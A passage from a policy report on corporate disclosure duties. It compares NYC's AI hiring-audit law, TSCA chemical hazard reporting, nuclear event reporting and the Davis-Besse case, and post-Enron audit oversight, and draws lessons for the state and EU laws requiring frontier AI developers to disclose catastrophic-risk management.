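Only 11 employers had posted both. The emails turned up two audits the searches had missed, so even a determined applicant might not find an audit that exists. The sample also leaned towards graduate jobs, and the list included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study, which may have raised the count. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits and found 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

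These figures look like very low compliance, but they don't measure it. If the 14 employers with city openings and posted audits were the only ones using covered tools, all covered employers had posted an audit. If all 267 were using them, only 5% had. The true figure could lie anywhere between, because nobody outside the companies knows how many the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, only some of which involve a breach:

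| Possible explanation | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No |
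| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not verify this. Another employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change hiring in this way, by making employers ask whether they need the software at all.

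### Why an employer might hide a bad audit

The audits that employers posted were nearly all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers contacted it. The posted audits are therefore a poor guide to how fair the tools are, though none of this proves that employers are hiding bad results.

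Posting a bad result can cost an employer more than breaking the law, because applicants and federal regulators could use it as evidence of discrimination. Suppose an employer with a ratio of 0.7 thinks that posting it would add a 5% chance of losing $10 million in a lawsuit, for an expected cost of $500,000. City fines for one violation lasting a year would total at most $547,500. If the employer has a 1% chance of paying that amount, the expected fine is about $5,500, and the gain from silence in the deterrence inequality is about 90 times as large. The city could narrow the gap by counting a separate violation for each applicant or job posting, since the law doesn't specify the unit. But an employer could avoid the fine altogether by giving the score less weight.

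Even posted audits can be incomplete. Auditors are allowed to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the audits in the study omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Most employers also rent their tools from vendors, and the auditor usually cannot see the training data or how the tools work internally. Independent audits of frontier developers could have the same problem.

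### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints, and hardly any arrived. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, puts the total at two in two years. Applicants have little basis for complaining, since they rarely know whether software scored them and almost never know how much the score counted. Those who did try to complain might not have got through. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller got the advice to take the complaint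 to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which Timko and Schmidt say concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but the difference suggests that DCWP missed problems in documents it reviewed. DLA Piper reports that DCWP staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

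The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits, so all 32 had already produced the main document the law requires. An employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt would have posted nothing and so would not have been reviewed.

### The city's response and the new commissioner

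DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The first argument is weak because DCWP had barely looked at the employers most likely to be breaking the law. DCWP agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

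But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the problems the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some of them.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely uses it. Timko and Schmidt's later account is more convincing, since DCWP reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

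Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP commissioner and given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new research division will also help with data-heavy investigations. In autumn 2026, Levine presented an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale now advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and decide who would respond if DCWP called.

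It is unclear how much of this will reach Local Law 144. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as possible if DCWP acted on the Comptroller's recommendations. More investigators should catch more defective audits. They would have a harder time with employers that claim to be exempt, because they would need to work out how much weight a recruiter gave a score, perhaps months after the decision.

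### Definitions that leave less to the employer

Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. All three employers in the example would then need an audit, and an investigator would only have to show that they used the screener. The researchers also suggest that employers post audits in a standard format in one public repository, which would make missing ones easier to spot. A drawback of the broader definition is that an employer whose recruiters mostly ignore the score would have to pay for an audit too.

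Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI for hiring, promotion and certain other decisions. As the Washington Legal Foundation describes it, this duty applies regardless of how much weight the AI's output gets. But Illinois does not require an audit, and by June it had postponed the rules on what the notice must contain.

Connecticut drew on New York's law when writing its own, which takes effect in October 2027. Employers will have to name the tool and explain what personal data it analyses and where that comes from, but they won't need a bias audit. The duty will apply only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers in Connecticut will also have to judge how much a score mattered.

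## Reports of chemical hazards to the US government

Chemical manufacturers, like New York employers, decide for themselves whether they have anything to disclose. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it learns that one of its chemicals may be dangerous. This requirement is the closest older parallel to a duty on AI developers to report dangerous capabilities. Both duties depend on what the company knows, often from its own tests, and both can apply before anyone gets hurt.

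Congress wrote the section because manufacturers had been slow to reveal hazards. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

### What a company must report

The duty covers any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must inform EPA immediately, unless it knows that EPA already has the information.

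EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that a company usually has reasonable support for concluding that a chemical poses a risk before it has proof. The company weighs how serious the effect is and how likely people are to be exposed to the chemical. The more serious the effect, the less exposure matters, and for cancer and birth defects the company should report whatever the level of exposure. It should not consider the chemical's economic benefits.

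The table applies these rules to a company with an industrial solvent. It also draws on *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a lawyers' guide from the 1990s.

| What the company learns | Must it report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rats given the solvent develop more benign tumours | Yes | A significant increase in tumours of any kind is enough |
| The same, but the solvent has not left the laboratory | Yes | The company may not assume that nobody will be exposed |
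| A toxicologist clearing out files finds an old memo about severe health effects | Possibly | Old information can count if the company has only now obtained it |
| A few workers feel sick after using it | No | Isolated minor effects don't count |
| A major journal has already published the finding | No | EPA counts as informed |
| Nothing, because nobody has tested it | No | There is no information to report |

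A company counts as having obtained information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it. The best mode rule was weaker on this point because it covered only what the inventor knew.

EPA first interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, then extended this to 30 calendar days in 2003. For contamination, EPA's *Reporting Requirements* requires companies to report emergencies by telephone at once but gives them 90 days to report other releases.

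Fines for late reports can be large because the act treats each day of delay as a separate violation. Hewlett-Packard filed nine section 8(e) reports after auditing its own sites under a settlement. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each could have been a million-dollar case, but the settlement capped the company's fines for the whole audit at $600,000.

### The 1991 amnesty

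By 1991 EPA had concluded from recent cases that some companies were explaining away results they should have reported. A company might find tumours in rats, weigh them against the other evidence and decide the risk was not real. Some companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that the fines were high enough to discourage anyone from going through old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it offered companies a one-time amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program.

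A company that joined had to search its files and hand over any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million, and EPA would seek no further section 8(e) penalties over those studies. The company also had to accept that its failure to report each study was a violation, give up its right to a hearing and have a responsible official certify the final list. EPA could still seek full penalties for anything the company wrongly left out, and it warned that it would pursue companies that did not join.

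The cap helped the worst offenders most. A company with only animal studies reached it at the 167th study and paid nothing more for any after that. A company with 1,000 such studies would have paid an average of $1,000 per study.

About 125 companies registered and submitted thousands of studies, according to the *Practitioner's Guide*. EPA had settled with 123 of the companies by 1996. By comparison, EPA received an average of 552 notices a year from all companies between 2022 and 2024.

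So even among companies willing to come forward, compliance in the law's first 14 years had been poor. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows what the other companies had in their files. The number of studies may also overstate the number of clear violations. Companies were protected only for the studies they submitted, so a cautious company had good reason to include doubtful ones, especially once it had reached the cap.

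The program shows that reducing penalties for companies that admit they failed to report information can get a regulator information it has no other way to find. But companies may then wait for the next amnesty before reporting. EPA tried to prevent this by offering the deal only once and by counting every study a company submitted as a prior violation if the company broke the rule again.

Participants also asked so many questions about when to report contamination that EPA withdrew that part of its guidance and postponed that part of the audit. It did not issue the final replacement guidance until 2003.

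### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. EPA said the company had information about PFOA's risks as early as 1981 and did not report it. The agency filed a complaint in 2004. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* reports that EPA accused DuPont of failing to disclose contamination connected with the plant and the results of studies on possible birth defects. By then, PFOA had polluted local water.

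In December 2005, DuPont settled and agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the $10.25 million the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental statute. The settlement also covered violations of a hazardous waste law.

DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). This explanation is somewhat plausible for contamination, because EPA had no settled guidance on it for more than a decade, although the statute applied throughout. The explanation is much less convincing for birth defects, which EPA's 1991 notice listed among the effects that companies should consider reporting without further evaluation. DuPont could have submitted such studies under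 the amnesty by paying at most $15,000 for each.

The record penalty was also small for such a long silence, at about $427,000 for each of the 24 years from 1981 to 2005. A company that expected to pay that much, and only if EPA found out, might well decide that a profitable product was worth the risk.

### Reports that EPA left unread

DuPont did report on GenX, the chemical it introduced to replace PFOA. Between 2006 and 2013 it sent EPA 16 reports, with evidence of cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory tests. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) says the reports were in ChemView, EPA's public database, but the agency appeared to be unaware of them when journalists wrote about them in 2016. EPA published toxicity assessments based largely on these reports in October 2021, more than 15 years after the first one arrived. By then,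 GenX had got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

By then EPA had almost stopped publishing new reports. It posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between January 2019 and November 2021, although it received at least 1,240 in that period. EPA blamed a lack of money and staff. It told Bloomberg Law that the employee who updated the website had retired, and that the law did not require it to keep the site up to date (*EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data*, 2021). The Intercept found that EPA had also moved some of the staff who posted reports to what staff called the "pizza tracker", a tool that let companies track their applications for new chemicals.

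Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the reports were hard to find even inside the agency and went into "a black hole". The EPA said its staff reviewed every report.

In January 2022 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group representing whistleblowers, sued for the missing reports, and EPA began posting them again later that month. EPA (2022) described this as the first phase of a move to automatic publication. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least led EPA to resume posting sooner.

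EPA could publish a report without anyone there having dealt with it. In October 2025 EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 reports, over five years' worth at the recent rate, and had marked 920 of them as high interest. The backlog supports the scientists' account more than the agency's earlier assurances. EPA now sends its staff weekly emails about new reports relevant to their work.

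As of 2026, the rules again provide for publication, though practice may differ. Reports without confidentiality claims go onto ChemView automatically, and a company that claims confidentiality must also supply a version with the confidential parts removed. EPA planned to publish new draft guidance for comment in 2026 because its existing guidance was more than 20 years old.

The reporting system is inexpensive by government standards. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* puts the agency's annual cost of handling the reports at about $500,000, which covers roughly the work of two full-time employees. Companies spend nearly six times as much preparing the reports.

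### The reward for not looking

A company that never tests its solvent has nothing to report under Section 8(e), however dangerous the solvent is. This is a more fundamental problem than missed deadlines or unread reports.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that it is rational for manufacturers not to research whether their products are toxic. People who sue a manufacturer over a disease that appears years after exposure have to prove that its product caused the disease. They will usually have no evidence if the manufacturer has done no research, but if it has, they may find evidence in its files. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce.

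Enforcing a reporting duty more strictly can make this worse. Suppose a test of the solvent costs $1 million and the company expects to gain $3 million from what it learns, perhaps by improving its manufacturing process. The test has a 20% chance of finding a serious hazard, and reporting one would cost the company $30 million in lost sales.

| Enforcement | Company does not test | Company tests | Its best choice |
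|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces the reporting duty | $0 | Gains $2 million | Test, and hide a bad result |
| EPA always catches and heavily fines concealment | $0 | Loses $4 million on average | Don't test |
| The same, plus a certain $10 million fine for not testing | Loses $10 million | Loses $4 million on average | Test, and report a bad result |

In the second row, the company skips a test that it would have run if it could have kept the result secret. The public would have learned nothing from a secret test, but without the test the company doesn't learn about the hazard either. An AI developer deciding whether to test a model for dangerous capabilities could face the same choice.

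Some real companies seem to have behaved this way. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous illness that government researchers linked to tampons in 1980. The researchers asked manufacturers for safety research and received almost none, then found the bacterium responsible in three to four weeks. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons over the previous five years. A court found that by the time of trial the company had done no studies on whether tampons were related to vaginal infections.

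A company does not always benefit from knowing little about its product's risks. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, lost early lawsuits partly because it had done so little testing, although later research suggested that the drug rarely or never caused birth defects. Better studies might have protected the company. But a company can't know in advance whether its results will be good, and its competitors can use any published findings without paying for them.

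EPA has tried to limit the problem through nonbinding guidance. It tells companies that they need not search for information but are responsible for what a prudent person in their position would know, and that deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. This might apply to a manager who refuses to open a laboratory's report. It is much harder to apply to a test that nobody ordered, because there is no result to show what the company would have learned.

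The pattern of reports fits Wagner's argument. Only about 35 companies and other bodies file section 8(e) notices in a typical year, averaging 16 each. EPA says nearly all the notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most reportable findings. The duty therefore falls mostly on companies that test, and a regulator that judged danger by the number of reports would suspect the wrong companies.

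### The power to order tests

A separate duty to test removes the advantage of not knowing about a hazard, as in the last row of the table. Congress seemed to want such a duty, since the 1976 act declared that developing adequate safety data "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture" and process chemicals. Section 4 let EPA require companies to test chemicals already on the market, but unless EPA did so, companies had no general duty to test them.

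EPA rarely required companies to test their chemicals. GAO (1980) found that no chemicals had been tested under the Toxic Substances Control Act and that basic data was lacking for most of the 55,000 in use. In 2005 GAO reported that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979.

Part of the reason was that the original act made EPA justify each demand by finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and many people might be exposed. If nobody had studied a chemical, EPA could struggle to show a possible risk without the data it wanted. Congress strengthened the act in 2016, but the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, in *EPA is shirking its responsibility to require chemical safety testing*, accused the agency of still not requiring enough tests.

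Under pesticide law, as Wagner describes, a manufacturer must carry out prescribed toxicity tests to get a pesticide onto the market or keep it there, so delay costs the company sales. Competitors that rely on the results must share the cost, so the company that pays for the research is less likely to be at a disadvantage.

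## Nuclear event reports and audited company accounts

A pesticide maker that refuses to test its product loses the right to sell it. Nuclear plant operators and listed companies risk a similar loss if they break their disclosure duties, and both sets of duties have kept much of their force for decades.

The comparison includes duties that held because studying only failures cannot show what prevents them. New York employers and chemical manufacturers decide for themselves whether they have anything to disclose, which may partly explain their silence, but nuclear operators also make the first judgment about whether an event is reportable. Listed companies pay their own auditors, just as New York employers pay for their own bias audits. Because these features appear in both the failures and the successes, neither can fully explain why a duty fails or holds.

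A duty still has force if breaking it has consequences, even if some companies break it. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, issued 71 "escalated" (more serious) enforcement actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. That was slightly above its five-year average. The figure covers all of the NRC's rules, not only those on reporting, but it shows that the agency regularly uses its powers.

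### Deadlines measured in hours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it wants immediate reports because it may have to act to protect the public, or may need accurate information when the public is worried. Operators therefore telephone first and, for many events, send a written report later. The examples in the table come from two federal rules in the eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) and *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73).

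| What happens at the plant | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The operator declares an emergency | One hour, and immediately after telling state or local agencies |
| Staff depart from the plant's operating limits, as the rules allow in an emergency | One hour |
| The protection system unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor | Four hours |
| The operator plans a press release about a safety problem | Four hours |
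| Staff find that a system needed to cool the reactor could have failed | Eight hours |
| A radioactively contaminated person goes to hospital | Eight hours |
| Any event on a separate list, including the departure from limits, the unexpected shutdown and the possible cooling failure above | Written report within 60 days |

Many of these triggers leave the operator little to interpret. It is clear whether a reactor has shut down, and the plant's instruments record the time. The operator may also have to report an event in which nobody was hurt. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. If one pump fails a test while the other works, the operator need not report a lost safety function. If neither pump would have worked, the operator must report it within eight hours, even if the reactor never needed them.

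The written report has to explain the event to a reader who knows reactors but not that particular plant. It gives the cause of each failure or human error, if known, the planned repairs, and any earlier similar events at the plant. During an event, the operator must also tell the NRC about "plant behavior that is not understood". AI developers would have a lot to report under a similar rule, because they often can't explain why a model did something.

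### Defects and personal liability

A supplier of reactor parts may discover a danger before any plant operator does. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, usually called Part 21, requires directors and responsible officers to notify the NRC when they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Plant operators can meet this duty through their event reports, so it matters most for suppliers.

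Suppose a valve maker finds that it used the wrong steel in one batch. Once it has documented the problem, it has 60 days to work out whether the valves could be dangerous, or to send the NRC an interim report. If the valves could be dangerous, staff must tell a director or officer within five working days. That person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 to follow up in writing. The NRC might therefore first hear about the steel about ten weeks after the valve maker documented the problem. Since the 60 days start only when that first document is complete, a company that is slow to finish it could take longer.

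A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC can personally face a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes. Under the best mode rule, a company could benefit from keeping its inventor ignorant. Part 21 makes it harder to benefit from ignorance, because it requires the company to have procedures for getting the information to someone who is personally liable.

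The valve maker must also keep its evaluation for at least five years, even if it decides that the steel is harmless. NRC inspectors can then read why the company did not file a report. New York's hiring law does not require employers to keep a record of why they decided their software was exempt, so investigators have little to examine.

### Inspectors at the plant and the licence to operate

The NRC also stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants. They can walk around the site, watch tests and read the operators' logs, so they may notice an event that nobody reported. The harbour authority in the ferry example would have something similar if one of its officials worked on board.

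Specialists also visit. According to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), the NRC's basic safety programme involved 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year at a typical reactor, or about 39 hours a week.

The licence backs up the inspectors, because an operator can't run a reactor without one and the NRC can suspend or revoke it. The licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and a timetable of tests. A chemical company can avoid learning about a hazard by not testing for it, but a nuclear operator that skips a required test breaks a rule.

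### Davis-Besse

Despite all this, an operator misled the NRC about one of the most serious problems ever found at a US reactor. In the 1990s, cracks began to appear at some plants around the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor's steel lid. If a nozzle broke off, the pressure inside could shoot it out, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August 2001 the NRC told operators to report how vulnerable their reactors were and what inspections they had done. Any operator that did not plan to inspect its lid by the end of the year had to explain why it was safe to wait.

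FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio already had a shutdown planned for early 2002. The company's nuclear subsidiary sent the NRC five letters arguing from past inspections that the plant was safe to run until then. According to the indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), employees claimed to have inspected areas of the reactor's lid that nobody could have inspected, and sent photographs with misleading captions. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple where leaking coolant had eaten into the lid.

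The scheduled shutdown exposed the problem. The resident inspectors had not stopped it, and the extra reporting duty had produced false reassurance. But anyone who inspected the area would find the cavity, and the plant could not postpone an inspection forever. The subsidiary later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements.

The consequences came in several forms:

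- **Fines on the company:** the NRC imposed a penalty of $5.45 million in 2005, the largest in its history, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Statement on Justice Department Davis-Besse Action* (2006). In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, and prosecutors deferred the case against it.
- **Action against individuals:** prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor. A jury convicted David Geisen, a former manager, whose sentence included four months of home confinement and three years of probation, as the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) reports. The NRC also sought to bar an engineer from the industry for five years.
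- **Lost production:** the plant stayed shut for two years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

FirstEnergy could not pass either payment on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). But the two payments together came to less than 4% of the company's annual income, which The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* put at $878 million. Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman, called the second payment "a slap on the wrist" and wanted the company's top executives held accountable.

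He had a point about the amount. The Justice Department said the $28 million reflected the revenue the subsidiary gained from the delay. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. If the gain was $28 million, even the combined penalty of $33.45 million would outweigh it only when the chance of detection was above about 84%.

The shutdown probably hurt the operator more than the fine did. If running for an extra 46 days brought in $28 million, two idle years would have cost about $440 million in revenue. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the plant needed repairs whether or not anyone had lied. But this rough estimate suggests why an operator would worry more about losing its permission to run than about a fine.

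### Fewer reports and fewer inspections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has narrowed its reporting rules before without making them ineffective. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports on events of little or no safety significance and kept those on significant ones. That can make a duty work better, since important reports are easier to miss among many trivial ones.

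The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may cut reporting requirements further. In the agency's *Proposed Rule* (2024), staff wanted to drop nonemergency reports that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or duplicated information the agency could get elsewhere. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul that would revise the rules on nonemergency events and defects, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

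Morgan Lewis reports that in 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved cutting safety inspection by about 38% and security inspection by 50%. At a typical reactor, the staff's plan would reduce direct safety inspection to 1,245 hours a year, or about 24 a week. Staff argue that the remaining hours will go to the greatest risks. That may be right, but inspectors will also have fewer chances to notice what an operator has left out of its reports. The nuclear reporting duties have kept their force so far, but with more inspection than they will now have.

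### What Congress added after Enron

Listed companies had to publish audited accounts long before Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used outside partnerships to keep debts off its books, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, so it could have lost far more than the audit fee if one of its auditors upset Enron.

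The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement, and that they have assessed the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the breach is wilful. Proving what an executive knew is hard, but having to sign gives executives a reason to ask questions first.

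The act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, instead of the managers who prepared the accounts. But the company still pays the auditor, and in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, this arrangement made auditors less truthful.

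Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and others at least once every three years, and the law requires it to publish reports on its findings. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so it doesn't compete with other public programmes for money. Its inspectors examine the evidence behind an audit. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, by contrast, missed most of the potential violations in the bias audits it reviewed.

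### How often the auditors fall short

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the board published in August 2026.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
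| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that 39% of the audits inspected across all firms in 2024 were deficient. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of those inspected in 2025 were deficient.

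These rates measure how often auditors gathered too little evidence, not how often companies' accounts were false. An auditor might check five contracts when the standards called for 20, and the revenue figure could still be correct. The board also chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common weak audits are. Even so, more than 20 years after Congress created the board, its inspectors found that about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton lacked enough evidence. Auditors of AI developers, who have far less experience to draw on, are unlikely to do better at first.

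The Big Four's 8% rate may overstate how much their audits have improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14–17%, and that the odds of so large a fall by chance were 1 in 14,000. EY attributes the fall in its own rate, from 28% to 5% in a year, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. After Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB, the SEC, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

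The post also notes that the board dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after giving them all the same date the year before. Firms can privately challenge a draft, so the gaps might mean that some firms got findings removed. The evidence for this is thin, and the post labels it as speculation. The board's enforcement record is more worrying. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, the board completed 28 actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. Deficiency rates alone can't distinguish better audits from weaker inspection, and the best mode figures have the same problem.

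### Which of these conditions AI has

The most obvious difference is that a frontier AI developer in the United States needs no licence to train a model or use it internally. A nuclear operator needs the NRC's permission to run its reactor, and a listed company can lose its listing if it stops filing audited accounts. Some AI developers, such as Google and Meta, are part of listed companies, but their executives certify financial reports, not safety test results.

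AI also lacks settled standards for how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what result should stop a release. A nuclear inspector can compare a pressure reading with the limit in the plant's licence, and a PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with written rules about evidence. An inspector who disagreed with an AI developer's judgment would often have only their own judgment to rely on.

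The third gap is that AI has had less practice with disclosure than nuclear power or accounting. Part 21 dates from 1977 and the current event reporting rules from 1983, and accountants have audited listed companies for even longer. Both fields have a supply of people who know what a normal plant or set of accounts looks like. Time alone should narrow this gap for AI, though models change much faster than reactors.

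Events the company can't control often expose false reports about reactors and accounts. Corrosion makes a hole, and a company with hidden debts eventually runs out of cash. If a developer misreports how an unreleased model behaved, there may never be an event that exposes the error. That makes it risky to copy the nuclear deadlines without also copying the inspections and the duty to keep records.

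One advantage for AI is that there are very few large developers. The NRC's old programme of 2,018 hours a year is roughly one inspector's full-time work, so giving the same attention to each of the five largest developers would take about five people. Recruiting five people who understand the models and do not already work for the developers would be harder than paying their salaries.

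## What the frontier AI laws require

Frontier developers in the United States do not need a licence, but three states have passed laws requiring them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. The European Union also requires disclosure, and its regulator can demand access to the models.

California's SB 53 took effect first, on January 1, 2026. As the law firm ZwillGen notes, it lacks three provisions of SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed: annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties based on the cost of computing.

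New York brought back the 72-hour deadline in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois brought back the audits in SB 315. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois doesn't require audits until a year later. New York also weakened its law before its effective date. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and the final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

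### The seven parts of each law

The state columns in the table come from the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) is the source for the information on the EU's powers and fines.

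| Part | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same, for models in New York | The same as California | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Trigger | A release, an incident or a quarterly date | The same | The same, plus an annual audit | Developing such a model, a serious incident or a request from the regulator |
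| Content | Framework, model reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same, plus a statement of ownership | The same as New York, plus an audit report | Risk assessments, safeguards and incidents |
| Recipient | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
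| Checker | No outside checker required | No outside checker required | Independent auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office, which can test models |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the office for ownership statements | Attorney General, and the agency for ownership statements | European Commission |
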